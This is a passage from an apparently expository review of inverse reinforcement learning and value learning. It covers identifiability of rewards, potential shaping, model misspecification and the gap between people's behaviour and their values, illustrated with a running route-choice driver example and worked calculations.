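On these figures, a demonstration would be worth up to 10 to 25 questions, but this is probably an overestimate. The simulated person's demonstrations came from a planning algorithm that knew the true weights, and the learner chose its questions by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues found in other tests that learning is faster with questions chosen for expected information, so a demonstration would presumably replace fewer of them.

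More demonstrations didn't always help. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one sped up learning for the lander and, early on, for highway driving. It slowed learning for the Fetch arm, although three were still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations with the arm. Poor demonstrations can make the learner confident in the wrong weights.

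They also tested DemPref on a real Fetch robot with 15 participants. Each participant trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Bıyık and colleagues had chosen these numbers because the two methods learned about equally well from a simulated person. That implies that each of the four extra demonstrations was worth just under four questions on average, well below the ten that the first demonstration saved in the simulated Fetch task. This fits the finding by Jeon and colleagues that demonstrations soon lose their advantage.

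In tests with real people, participants judged that the mixed system's robot performed the task better than the robot trained only on demonstrations, and said they would rather use the mixed system in future. Many of them had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The demonstration-only system often put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, and in many cases its robot didn't try to reach the target.

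However, participants did not find the mixed system significantly easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for 15 questions, and several participants complained about the wait. A fair measure of a question's burden on the user should include these delays, which a faster computer could reduce.

The method by Merker and colleagues, in which the robot asks about features that its teaching data left unclear, deals with poor demonstrations more directly. Before the first question, the robot keeps the estimated weights for features that the demonstrations covered well, resets the weights for those they neglected, and sets the weights close to zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. Otherwise the robot would have to use its first questions to correct errors from the demonstrations. Each question also comes with an explanation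 of which features to focus on.

In simulations of two robot-arm tasks, each starting with ten demonstrations, the corrected starting point improved on standard question-asking by up to 30.8 percent when there were few questions. In a user study, the corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved estimates of the reward.

The same approach would suit the Roadworld driver. An app could estimate fairly well from her trips how much she cares about comfort, keep that estimate, and ask her only about routes that differ in fuel and time. If she answered reliably, three well-chosen questions would cut the range of possible splits between fuel and time to an eighth of its original size.

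### Learning the values from demonstrations instead

*MORAL* (2022) also starts with demonstrations and continues with questions, but learns something different from each. It first learns several reward functions from expert demonstrations through adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one program imitates the experts while another is trained to distinguish the imitation from the experts' own behaviour. It then uses comparison queries to learn how to balance the reward functions. In two simulated grid worlds, the method learned social norms efficiently and could adapt an agent's behaviour to a variety of preferences.

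MORAL learns what the experts value from good behaviour alone and asks a new user only how to balance those values, which reverses the roles of behaviour and questions in the 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. MORAL may therefore misjudge options that the experts never chose, a problem that the 2026 method solves with comparisons. However, it can serve a new user whose behaviour nobody has recorded.

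## When even unlimited behaviour leaves the values undetermined

Even if a driver always chose perfectly by her values, an observer who recorded an unlimited number of her trips might still be unable to tell what those values are. The problem is worst when the observer has no grounding and must infer a complete reward function from behaviour.

### Why so many rewards fit

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper gives the exact condition for a reward function to fit a policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

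(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of each next state under the policy and under action a. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent keeps to the policy. So the condition is that, from every state, the policy's next move leads somewhere at least as valuable, on average, as action a would.

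A reward that is zero everywhere always passes this test because it makes the left side zero, so no amount of observation can rule it out.

Amin and Singh treat this as a superficial problem. An agent that is indifferent to everything could behave in any way at all, so they excuse a method for failing to recognise one. They also don't mind that behaviour leaves the units of the reward open. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every environment they consider, so nothing depends on which version the observer writes down. (This works because their agents never stop. On a car trip, adding 1 to the reward of every stretch would favour routes with more stretches.)

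They are more concerned about two rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may be rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path. The observer can't tell which is true without seeing the agent in a maze with different walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y if that takes at most 4 steps and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows that y is rewarding and gives an idea of how much.

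### Potential shaping

A reward function can also change drastically without any effect on the best behaviour. In potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, each state gets an arbitrary number Φ, called its potential. Every move from state s to state s′ then has the new reward

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A driver can go from home to work directly or over a bridge, and each of these three places is a state. Let γ be 1, and let the bridge have a potential of 3 and the other two states a potential of 0.

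| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | −2 | +1 |
| Bridge to work | −2 | −5 |
| Home to work directly | −5 | −5 |
| Total over the bridge | −4 | −4 |

The driver gains 3 on reaching the bridge and loses it on leaving, so the totals stay the same. The bridge route's total is 1 higher than the alternative's under both rewards, so a driver who follows the noisy choice model with β = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time in either case. Yet the two rewards are incompatible as descriptions of what she wants. Under one she mildly dislikes both stretches, and under the other she enjoys driving to the bridge and hates the rest.

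Shaping preserves the best policy in every environment only if the program recalculates the potential terms when the roads change. A program that stores one number per turning doesn't do this. Suppose the police close the bridge and send everyone who heads for it back home. Under the original reward, each attempt earns the driver −2, but a program that has learned a reward of +1 for turning towards the bridge would have her drive in circles for ever.

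Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much freedom remains when the agent follows the noisy choice model. Pick any function v of the states. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π and gives each state the value v:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent constraints, which leaves n numbers undetermined. In a task the size of Firefighters, with 400 states and five actions, unlimited observation would provide 1,600 constraints on 2,000 rewards.

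### What each kind of evidence can't detect

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what ambiguity remains for many kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the model predicts.

| Unlimited evidence | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
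| A noisy-optimal policy | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and changes to moves that no trajectory can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories and parts of them | Changes to impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectories and parts of them | Changes to impossible moves, multiplication by a positive number and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order |

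The first two rows describe complete policies, and recorded trips can reveal less. A noisy driver eventually visits every road she can reach, but a perfect driver never leaves her best routes. We can learn little from a perfect driver's trips about the rewards elsewhere, except that they aren't high enough to make another route better.

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because, as with noisy trips, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the options are in value. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

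Comparing parts of trajectories would distinguish the two rewards in the bridge example. An observer could ask the driver whether she would rather drive from home to the bridge or not drive at all. The original reward favours staying at home, and the shaped reward favours the drive. But I doubt that people can answer such questions as the theory requires, because the driver would have to ignore that she ends up at the bridge.

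How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. If a program only needs the best policy for the same environment, the ambiguity in the first four rows is harmless, since every reward that fits leads to a policy that is also best under the true reward. But error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best policy when outcomes are uncertain, because a person's ranking of three outcomes as good, middling and bad doesn't determine whether she would take the middling one over an even chance of the other two.

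Changing the environment is much more dangerous. Suppose an action breaks a social norm, and somebody notices half the time. The true reward is −10 if somebody notices and 0 otherwise, an average of −5. A reward of 0 if somebody notices and −10 otherwise has the same average and explains the same behaviour. If people now notice only one violation in ten, the true average rises to −1, while the average under the wrong reward falls to −9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the evidence can't be used to detect shifts of reward between outcomes that leave the average unchanged, the average under the learned reward could be any number wherever the outcome probabilities change. This result applies only to rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

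They also prove that combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity if each detects changes that the other misses. But within one fixed environment, most kinds of evidence miss largely the same changes.

### Known scores and unknown weights

A grounding removes most of this freedom. A program that must build the reward from known scores can't add an arbitrary potential, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 normally rules out a reward that is zero everywhere.

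What remains is a set of inequalities. Let Δ₁ be the chosen route's score on value 1 minus the rejected route's score, and so on for the m values. If the driver chooses perfectly, her weights must satisfy

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_mΔ_m ≥ 0

Each choice places a constraint of this form on the feasible set. Larian and colleagues express other kinds of feedback in the same form. For example, a person who corrects a robot's path reveals that the corrected path scores at least as high as the original.

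No number of cuts can separate two values that always rise and fall together. Suppose that on a certain road network, any route that gains on efficiency gains exactly half as much on sustainability. The inequality becomes

(efficiency weight + ½ × sustainability weight) × Δ_efficiency + comfort weight × Δ_comfort ≥ 0

so choices depend only on how the sum in brackets compares with the comfort weight. In all three rows of this table it is three times as large:

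| Driver | Efficiency | Sustainability | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The three drivers will always take the same routes, although B doesn't care about fuel and C doesn't care about time. Even the comfort weight is undetermined and can lie anywhere between 0.14 and 0.25. A weaker link of this kind spoiled the learned weights in Roadworld. Noisy choices wouldn't separate the three drivers either, unless the observer already knew β.

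Behaviour can also fail to reveal how much someone cares about a single value. Suppose a driver likes to gain height, and each stretch of road scores the height at its end minus the height at its start. All routes between the same two places have the same total score, so her choice of route never reveals how much she cares about height. This score is a potential-shaping term, with height as the potential.

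### Changing the environment

Behaviour in an environment cannot reveal an adjustment to the weights that leaves the score differences between all pairs of possible trajectories unchanged. On the road network above, adding 1 to the sustainability weight for every 0.5 taken from the efficiency weight is one such adjustment. In their Theorem 1, Larian and colleagues state the general rule that if a second environment contains a score difference in a direction missing from the first, some wrong weights will fit everything in the first environment and fail in the second.

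The theorem covers comparisons as well as behaviour, provided that both concern trajectories possible in the first environment. An app that asks its users about existing routes would therefore have the same ambiguity as one that only observes them. It could avoid this by asking about an imaginary road, as transport surveys can. A road that scores 1 higher on efficiency, 0.5 lower on sustainability and the same on comfort would raise the total by 0.2 for driver A and 0.75 for driver B, but lower it by 0.43 for driver C.

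To see how much the environment matters, Larian and colleagues computed the feasible set from every optimal demonstration in each of 200 random layouts of a six-square grid with two types of square. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible weights and others a much larger region.

They then had a simulated teacher pick a few informative environments from a pool of 50 before choosing what feedback to give in each. On a six-by-six grid, about four environments were enough with demonstrations as feedback, and the learned weights led to perfect behaviour in layouts the learner had never seen. Spreading the same amount of feedback evenly worked less well. But the teacher used the true weights to choose, so the experiment shows that a few good environments can be enough without showing how an observer would find them.

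Amin and Singh let the observer do the choosing. If the observer can build any environment at all, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure has three steps:

1. Offer the agent a choice between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each environment halves the candidates for the best state.
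2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, halving the range each time.

With 100 states and a permitted error of 0.01, each step takes about seven environments, or 21 in all. But this is hardly the easily obtained behaviour that the conjecture describes, because the agent's moves in each environment serve as answers to a list of questions, and nobody could rebuild a real setting such as a city to ask them.

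Amin and Singh acknowledge that such power is unrealistic, so they also tested an observer who could only place walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even their best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to shrink the feasible set as much as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. Random mazes reduced it only to 0.97, which the chosen mazes reached after 16 rounds.

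The follow-up paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), points out that letting a person and a robot act together, as in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't remove the ambiguity if they stay in one environment.

### Observing more than one agent

Observing someone who discounts the future differently can serve the same purpose as observing a second environment. Suppose another driver in the bridge example has the same rewards but a γ of 0.5, so she counts the second stretch half as much. Under the original reward, the bridge route totals −3 for her against −5 for the direct route, and with β = 1 she takes it 88 percent of the time. Under the shaped rewards from the table, the bridge route totals −1.5, so an observer using them would predict that she takes it 97 percent of the time. The observer can therefore detect the invented potential at the bridge from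 her choices, but never from the patient driver's.

Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two noisy-optimal agents with the same reward function determine that function up to a constant, if the agents' discount factors or environments differ in the right way. When the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test that researchers can run before observing anybody. They build a matrix from the two agents' transition probabilities and discount factors. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix is 2n − 1. A similar test covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which is the case of a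 known grounding. This test is easier to pass with fewer features. The rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so they give a separate result for estimated probabilities.

They also prove that if the state includes something that develops independently of everything the agent does, such as the weather, no number of agents is enough to identify an unrestricted reward function. A driver may love sunshine, but all her routes have the same weather, so her choice of route doesn't reveal this. That doesn't matter for choosing routes, but it would if she were deciding where to live.

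The main difficulty with using several agents to learn value systems is that all of these results assume the agents share exactly the same reward function. Drivers with different weights don't, and those differences are what the observer wants to learn. If a program pools the behaviour of a hurried driver in one city with that of a thrifty driver in another, it may find no reward that fits both, or it may find one that fits but describes neither driver. The results are safer to apply to a single driver who moves between cities, or whose roads and fuel prices change, as long as her weights stay the same.

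### Acting well when the weights remain unknown

Sometimes no further evidence is available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods then pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case:

1. Define the loss from each possible decision under each possible reward.
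2. For each decision, find the reward in the feasible set that makes the loss largest.
3. Choose the decision for which this largest loss is smallest.

The loss remaining after step 3 measures how uninformative the evidence is for the intended use. It indicates how large an error the ambiguity could cause, whereas the analysis by Skalse and colleagues shows only whether it could cause any error.

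For example, suppose the imaginary road has been built, and an app must either recommend it or not to a user whose weights are known only to lie between those of drivers B and C. If the app recommends the road, she loses at most 0.43, which happens if she resembles C. If it doesn't, she misses a gain of at most 0.75, which happens if she resembles B. The app should therefore recommend the road, even though it is still unclear whether she cares about fuel.

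Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their method with a simulated agent called Alice, who moves along a three-lane road and values the balls, squares and triangles on it at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The program has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. It receives one demonstration, three comparisons of trajectories and two comparisons of policies. The rewards that fit this evidence give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The program reports the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. The true answer is 0.39. A program that picked one of those rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

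The example also shows that a worst-case guarantee may be of little use. The range includes zero, so the program can't establish even that Alice prefers steering right. The method is deliberately pessimistic, giving an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. Lazzati and Metelli justify this by assuming that the program has no probabilities for the rewards. If it does have them, minimising the average loss may make more sense where mistakes do little harm.

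### Checking whether the demonstrations suffice

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do use probabilities, and give a robot a way to decide when it has seen enough:

1. As in DemPref, the robot works out how probable different reward functions are, given the demonstrations. It then draws a large sample of them.
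2. It computes the best policy for the most probable reward.
3. For each sampled reward, it calculates how far this policy falls short of the best possible one, as a share of how far random behaviour would fall short.
4. It takes a high percentile of these shortfalls, usually the 95th, with a margin for sampling error.
5. If the result is below a chosen threshold, it stops asking for demonstrations.

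A threshold of 0.3, for example, means the robot is 95 percent confident that its shortfall is at most 30 percent of random behaviour's. Expressing the shortfall as a share avoids the problem that rewards have no natural units.

Trinh and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks. In the two with a finite number of states, each demonstration showed one correct action in one state. The robot's decisions to stop in these two tasks were almost always right, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and missed opportunities) near 1 at every threshold. A robot that checked its policy against held-back demonstrations was about as accurate but needed more demonstrations. A robot that stopped when its policy no longer changed often stopped too early, presumably because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged.

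For a threshold of 0.3 in a grid world, two older formulas require 180,451 and 406,014 demonstrations, whereas the new method gave bounds close to zero after five or six demonstrations on a five-by-five grid. Its accuracy stayed above 95 percent until about 30 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but once about 20 percent were, the robot began to stop too early more than 5 percent of the time. Letting the robot choose the states for the demonstrations reduced the number it needed by about 13 percent.

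In a user study with 11 people, the robot using the new method stopped after demonstrations in 22 percent of the states in a grid world and 25 percent in a driving task, compared with 45 to 69 percent for the other two methods. The new method needed over 60 percent fewer demonstrations than in simulation, probably because people chose informative ones, so the numbers may not carry over to recorded behaviour.

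The test measures only whether the robot will behave well in the environment where it learned. A program that matched every trip of drivers A, B and C would pass even if it could not identify which driver it was observing. But a researcher could adapt the test. The robot can check predictions for a new road network by computing the shortfalls on that network, and it can check a statement about someone's weights by measuring how widely the sampled weights vary. If the sampled weights for fuel are still spread as widely as before the first demonstration, the demonstrations contain no evidence about fuel.

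### Conditions for three different aims

The conditions below assume that the person acts on her values, which real people often fail to do.

Copying her behaviour in the same setting requires neither a grounding nor weights, only that:

- the records show what she does in every state where the system will have to act
- the available actions and their consequences stay the same.

Predicting her choices in a new setting requires that:

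- her weights and her understanding of the values stay the same
- the observer knows which options she turned down in the old setting, and can score old and new options on every value
- if she chooses perfectly, all the weights in the feasible set favour the same new option
- if she chooses noisily, her β stays the same and the score differences between the new options are combinations of differences she has already faced
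- if there is no grounding, the records cover environments or discount factors that differ enough to determine the reward function, or at least its best policy in the new setting.

Stating her weights requires that:

- the grounding is known, including its units, and the weights have a fixed sum
- the observer knows which options she turned down
- across all her recorded choices, nobody could calculate the score differences on one value as a fixed weighted sum of the differences on the others
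- she either chooses noisily in the way the model assumes, or chooses perfectly and has faced trade-offs just on either side of the point where she would be indifferent. In the perfect case, the records give a range for each weight, which shrinks as those trade-offs get closer together.

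## When people do not act on their values

The methods described so far assume that people choose according to their values and make only random mistakes. Random mistakes average out over enough trips, but systematic ones usually don't. Ten years of records can therefore produce the same wrong weights as ten weeks, with less statistical uncertainty.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues build this premise into their 2026 model by assuming that agents consider things other than their values only to break ties. Taken literally, this means that money hardly ever affects a driver's route. A traveller whose weights put the highway 0.4 ahead would take it however high the toll. The researchers offer the assumption as a hypothesis about what artificial agents can usefully reproduce, and plan to test it in real settings. They don't present it as a claim about human psychology, and they cite Jonathan Haidt,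 who holds that fast intuitions drive most moral judgements. Adding money to the list of values would account for tolls, but someone would have to measure the cost of every trip, and some other motive would always be missing.

### Five ways to misread a driver

The table starts from the traveller who takes the highway on 60 percent of days, which gave a weight on efficiency of w = 0.36 at β = 1. Each further row adds one invented fact that the observer doesn't know, while her values stay the same.

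| What the observer doesn't know | Days on the highway | Inferred w |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 0.36 |
| The highway has a toll, which counts for 0.6 points with her | 45% | 0.90 |
| Roadworks close the highway on half of all days | 30% | 1 |
| She believes the highway scores −2.5 on efficiency, not −2.1 | 56.5% | 0.49 |
| On one day in five she takes the city centre out of habit | 48% | 0.80 |
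| She chose at random for the first 50 of 100 trips | 55% | 0.54 |

All of these errors make her look keener on speed than she is, but similar errors could just as easily have the opposite effect. For example, a toll in the city centre would make her look keener on saving fuel than she is.

The most obvious problem is that people also act on other motives and incentives. A courier who earns a bonus for early deliveries takes the fastest road however much she values saving fuel.

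A lack of options can distort the inference even more. Someone who drives to work because no bus goes there reveals nothing about how much she cares about pollution. With the roadworks, the traveller's choices look so lopsided that no weight between 0 and 1 fits them, so the program sets the weight to 1, which would mean she cares only about time, when in fact she gives fuel the larger weight. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a wrong list of options can be catastrophic for this kind of inference.

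People with false beliefs may choose well given what they believe. A traveller who overestimates how long the highway takes would use it more often if she knew the actual time. Some false beliefs are common enough to be predictable. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites evidence that people underestimate the effects of inertia and overestimate their control over chance events.

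People who act from habit or weak will may disagree with their own choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

Finally, people act while they are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries many genres before finding out that he likes thrillers. His early choices mostly reflect curiosity. This is the only error in the table that shrinks by itself as observations accumulate. After 1,000 trips, the 50 random ones would move the traveller's inferred w only to 0.38.

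### The same trips under a different β

Even if the traveller's mistakes really are random, the observer has to know how often she makes them. With β left open, the earlier calculation of w becomes

w = (0.8 − 0.405 ÷ β) ÷ 1.1

| Assumed β | Inferred w |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.69 |

The same trips imply that she cares more about fuel than time if β = 1, and the reverse if β = 2. They establish only that w is below 0.73, which a perfectly rational traveller would have revealed with a single trip.

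This seems to conflict with a theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) that an observer with the wrong β still learns a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. The theorem holds because the observer can compensate for the wrong β by scaling the whole reward function. A program that requires the weights to sum to 1 can't do this, so it distorts the ratio between them. It would do better to leave the sum free while fitting and rescale the weights afterwards. That takes at least two pairs of routes with different trade-offs, because one pair can't determine two free weights.

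An observer could also measure β directly. Suppose one route is 0.5 better than another on both values. If the weights sum to 1, its total is 0.5 higher whatever w is. If the traveller takes it on 73 percent of days, the log of the odds is 1, so β is 2. With that β, the original trips imply a w of 0.54. This works only if she is equally careful on both journeys and has no other reason to choose either route.

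### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

A more ambitious approach would try to learn from behaviour both what a person wants and how her behaviour departs from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

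They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, biases included. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner turns the one into the other. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy.
2. The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward.
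3. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program that outputs the policy needs to be only slightly longer than one that outputs the pair.
4. A few more instructions turn the policy into an absurd explanation. Perhaps the person wants nothing and acts mechanically. Perhaps she values each action she takes for its own sake. Or perhaps she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.
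5. These explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one available, and a preference for simplicity won't rule them out.
6. A sensible explanation is probably a good deal more complex, since it has to specify all of a person's biases.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives the same behaviour, and makes the explanation only slightly longer. In the running example, a traveller with w = 0.9 and a β of −2.1 would also take the highway on 60 percent of days. She would care mostly about time and tend to pick the route she thinks is worse. Nobody would believe this explanation, but it is consistent with her trips.

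The first step is trivially true. The steps about length depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code, and this assumption is plausible for any language in ordinary use.

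However, an explanation that is "almost as simple" as another can still be far less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the sensible explanation were the shorter one, even a difference in length that the theorem allows could strongly favour it.

A lot depends on the last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture. One of their arguments for it concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of behaviour would have to include the size of every such effect. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what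 is rational, that people even disagree with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour. These arguments make the conjecture likely but do not prove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. Value system learning already makes some, such as the fixed list of values and the ban on negative weights. But these don't determine w, because any w is consistent with the observed behaviour if paired with a strange enough planner.

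Asking people about their values raises the same problem. An answer is also behaviour, and it is evidence of a person's values only if people usually answer sincerely and know what they value. Most of us assume this about each other every day. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, so they must share some normative assumptions.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

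No model of human choice is exactly right. Skalse and Abate cite research that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. These differences matter because a slightly wrong model can give values that are more than slightly wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2022) asked when a wrong model of how people choose actions still identifies the best policies correctly. A model that assumes perfect rationality must be exactly right. The noisy choice model works as long as the person takes the best actions most often in each state and every other action at least sometimes, whatever the exact probabilities. But for the ranking of all policies to be correct as well, the model can be wrong only about β.

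Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion in their 2024 paper. They measure the error in a reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all policies correctly. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what each action leads to, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5. Two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

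The bridge example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program assumes a discount factor of 1 and adds a spurious bonus of 1,000 for reaching the bridge and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. The two cancel out, so the program still fits the driver's trips perfectly. If the true factor is 0.99, the penalty counts for only 990, and the bridge route gains 10 points, when the real difference between the routes was about 1.

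A known grounding prevents this particular failure because it rules out invented bonuses. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still includes the true reward.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also begin by proving that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small change to the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose odd behaviour is confined to exactly the actions the observer recorded, and they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

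Their positive result limits the average squared error in the reward parameters to

(2 ÷ c) × the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

The divergence is Kullback-Leibler, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is the lowest curvature of the fit. The theorem requires c to be above zero, which isn't true for all behaviour.

For the traveller with two routes, c is about 0.26 at β = 1. When she takes the city-centre route out of habit on one day in five, her behaviour diverges from the model by 0.03. For this divergence, the formula allows an error of up to 0.48 in w. The actual error in the table was 0.44, so the guarantee holds. But even this small divergence can make someone who puts fuel first appear to put speed first.

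Hong and colleagues tested their theory on small grids, where simulated agents underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future, and on the Lunar Lander game. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this imitation into the observer's model, the observer's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved.

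This is encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, and the better models already contained the behaviour they were meant to explain. Outside an experiment, nobody has a model of how a driver would behave under every possible set of weights. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, and that the distance they use to measure error can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite ways.

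Misjudging how people are irrational can harm inference about their values more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that treating biased agents as merely noisy damaged the inference far more than the choice of bias did. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the agent is noisily rational concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

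### Clicks and answers

Online platforms infer preferences from behaviour on a large scale, and they can mistake what people do for what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. They cite experiments in which people who gave up social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

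Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each post, the impulsive self moves on to the next with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self has had enough after any given post with probability 1 − q, and once it has, it gets nothing from further posts.

The reflective self therefore wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts on average, and impulse adds another p ÷ (1 − p). In the table, q is 0.9, a useful post is worth 1.5, and 1 is subtracted for the time each post takes. These figures are all invented.

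| p | Posts per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

As the posts get more tempting, visits get longer and the user gets less out of them. At p = 0.9 the reflective self would rather not open the app, so the platform's figures improve steadily until the user suddenly quits. But long visits can also be a good sign. A user with no impulsive self who wants 14 posts also views 14, and gains 7 from them. The length of the visit alone doesn't distinguish this user from the one who gains 1.

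In this model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as a direct measure of what they want. The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Most people would probably agree, but this is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

Temptation probably affects drivers less than people scrolling through videos. The bigger risk for a navigation app is that it influences the behaviour it learns from. If it recommends the city centre because a driver usually goes that way, and she usually goes that way because the app recommends it, her trips are weak evidence of her values.

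Asking people is not necessarily more reliable. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a two-part review, collects definitions and evidence from many fields. Even a small gap between what people say and what they do can have a large effect on the inference. If the traveller who takes the highway on 60 percent of days said she would take it on 69 percent, her inferred w would fall from 0.36 to 0.

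Researchers have tried to reduce hypothetical bias, for example by putting respondents under oath. The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* assesses how well such methods work. Even without this bias, other errors would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values depend on the order of the questions.

A gap between what people say and what they do doesn't show which is wrong. Someone who says she cares about fuel but always takes the fast road may be overstating how much she cares, or she may have a boss who is strict about time. Surveys and observed behaviour fail for different reasons. A survey can rule out tolls, roadworks and false beliefs about the routes by describing the options fully, while on real trips people bear the consequences of their choices. If both give the same value weights, that is better evidence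 than either alone.

### Repairs and what they assume

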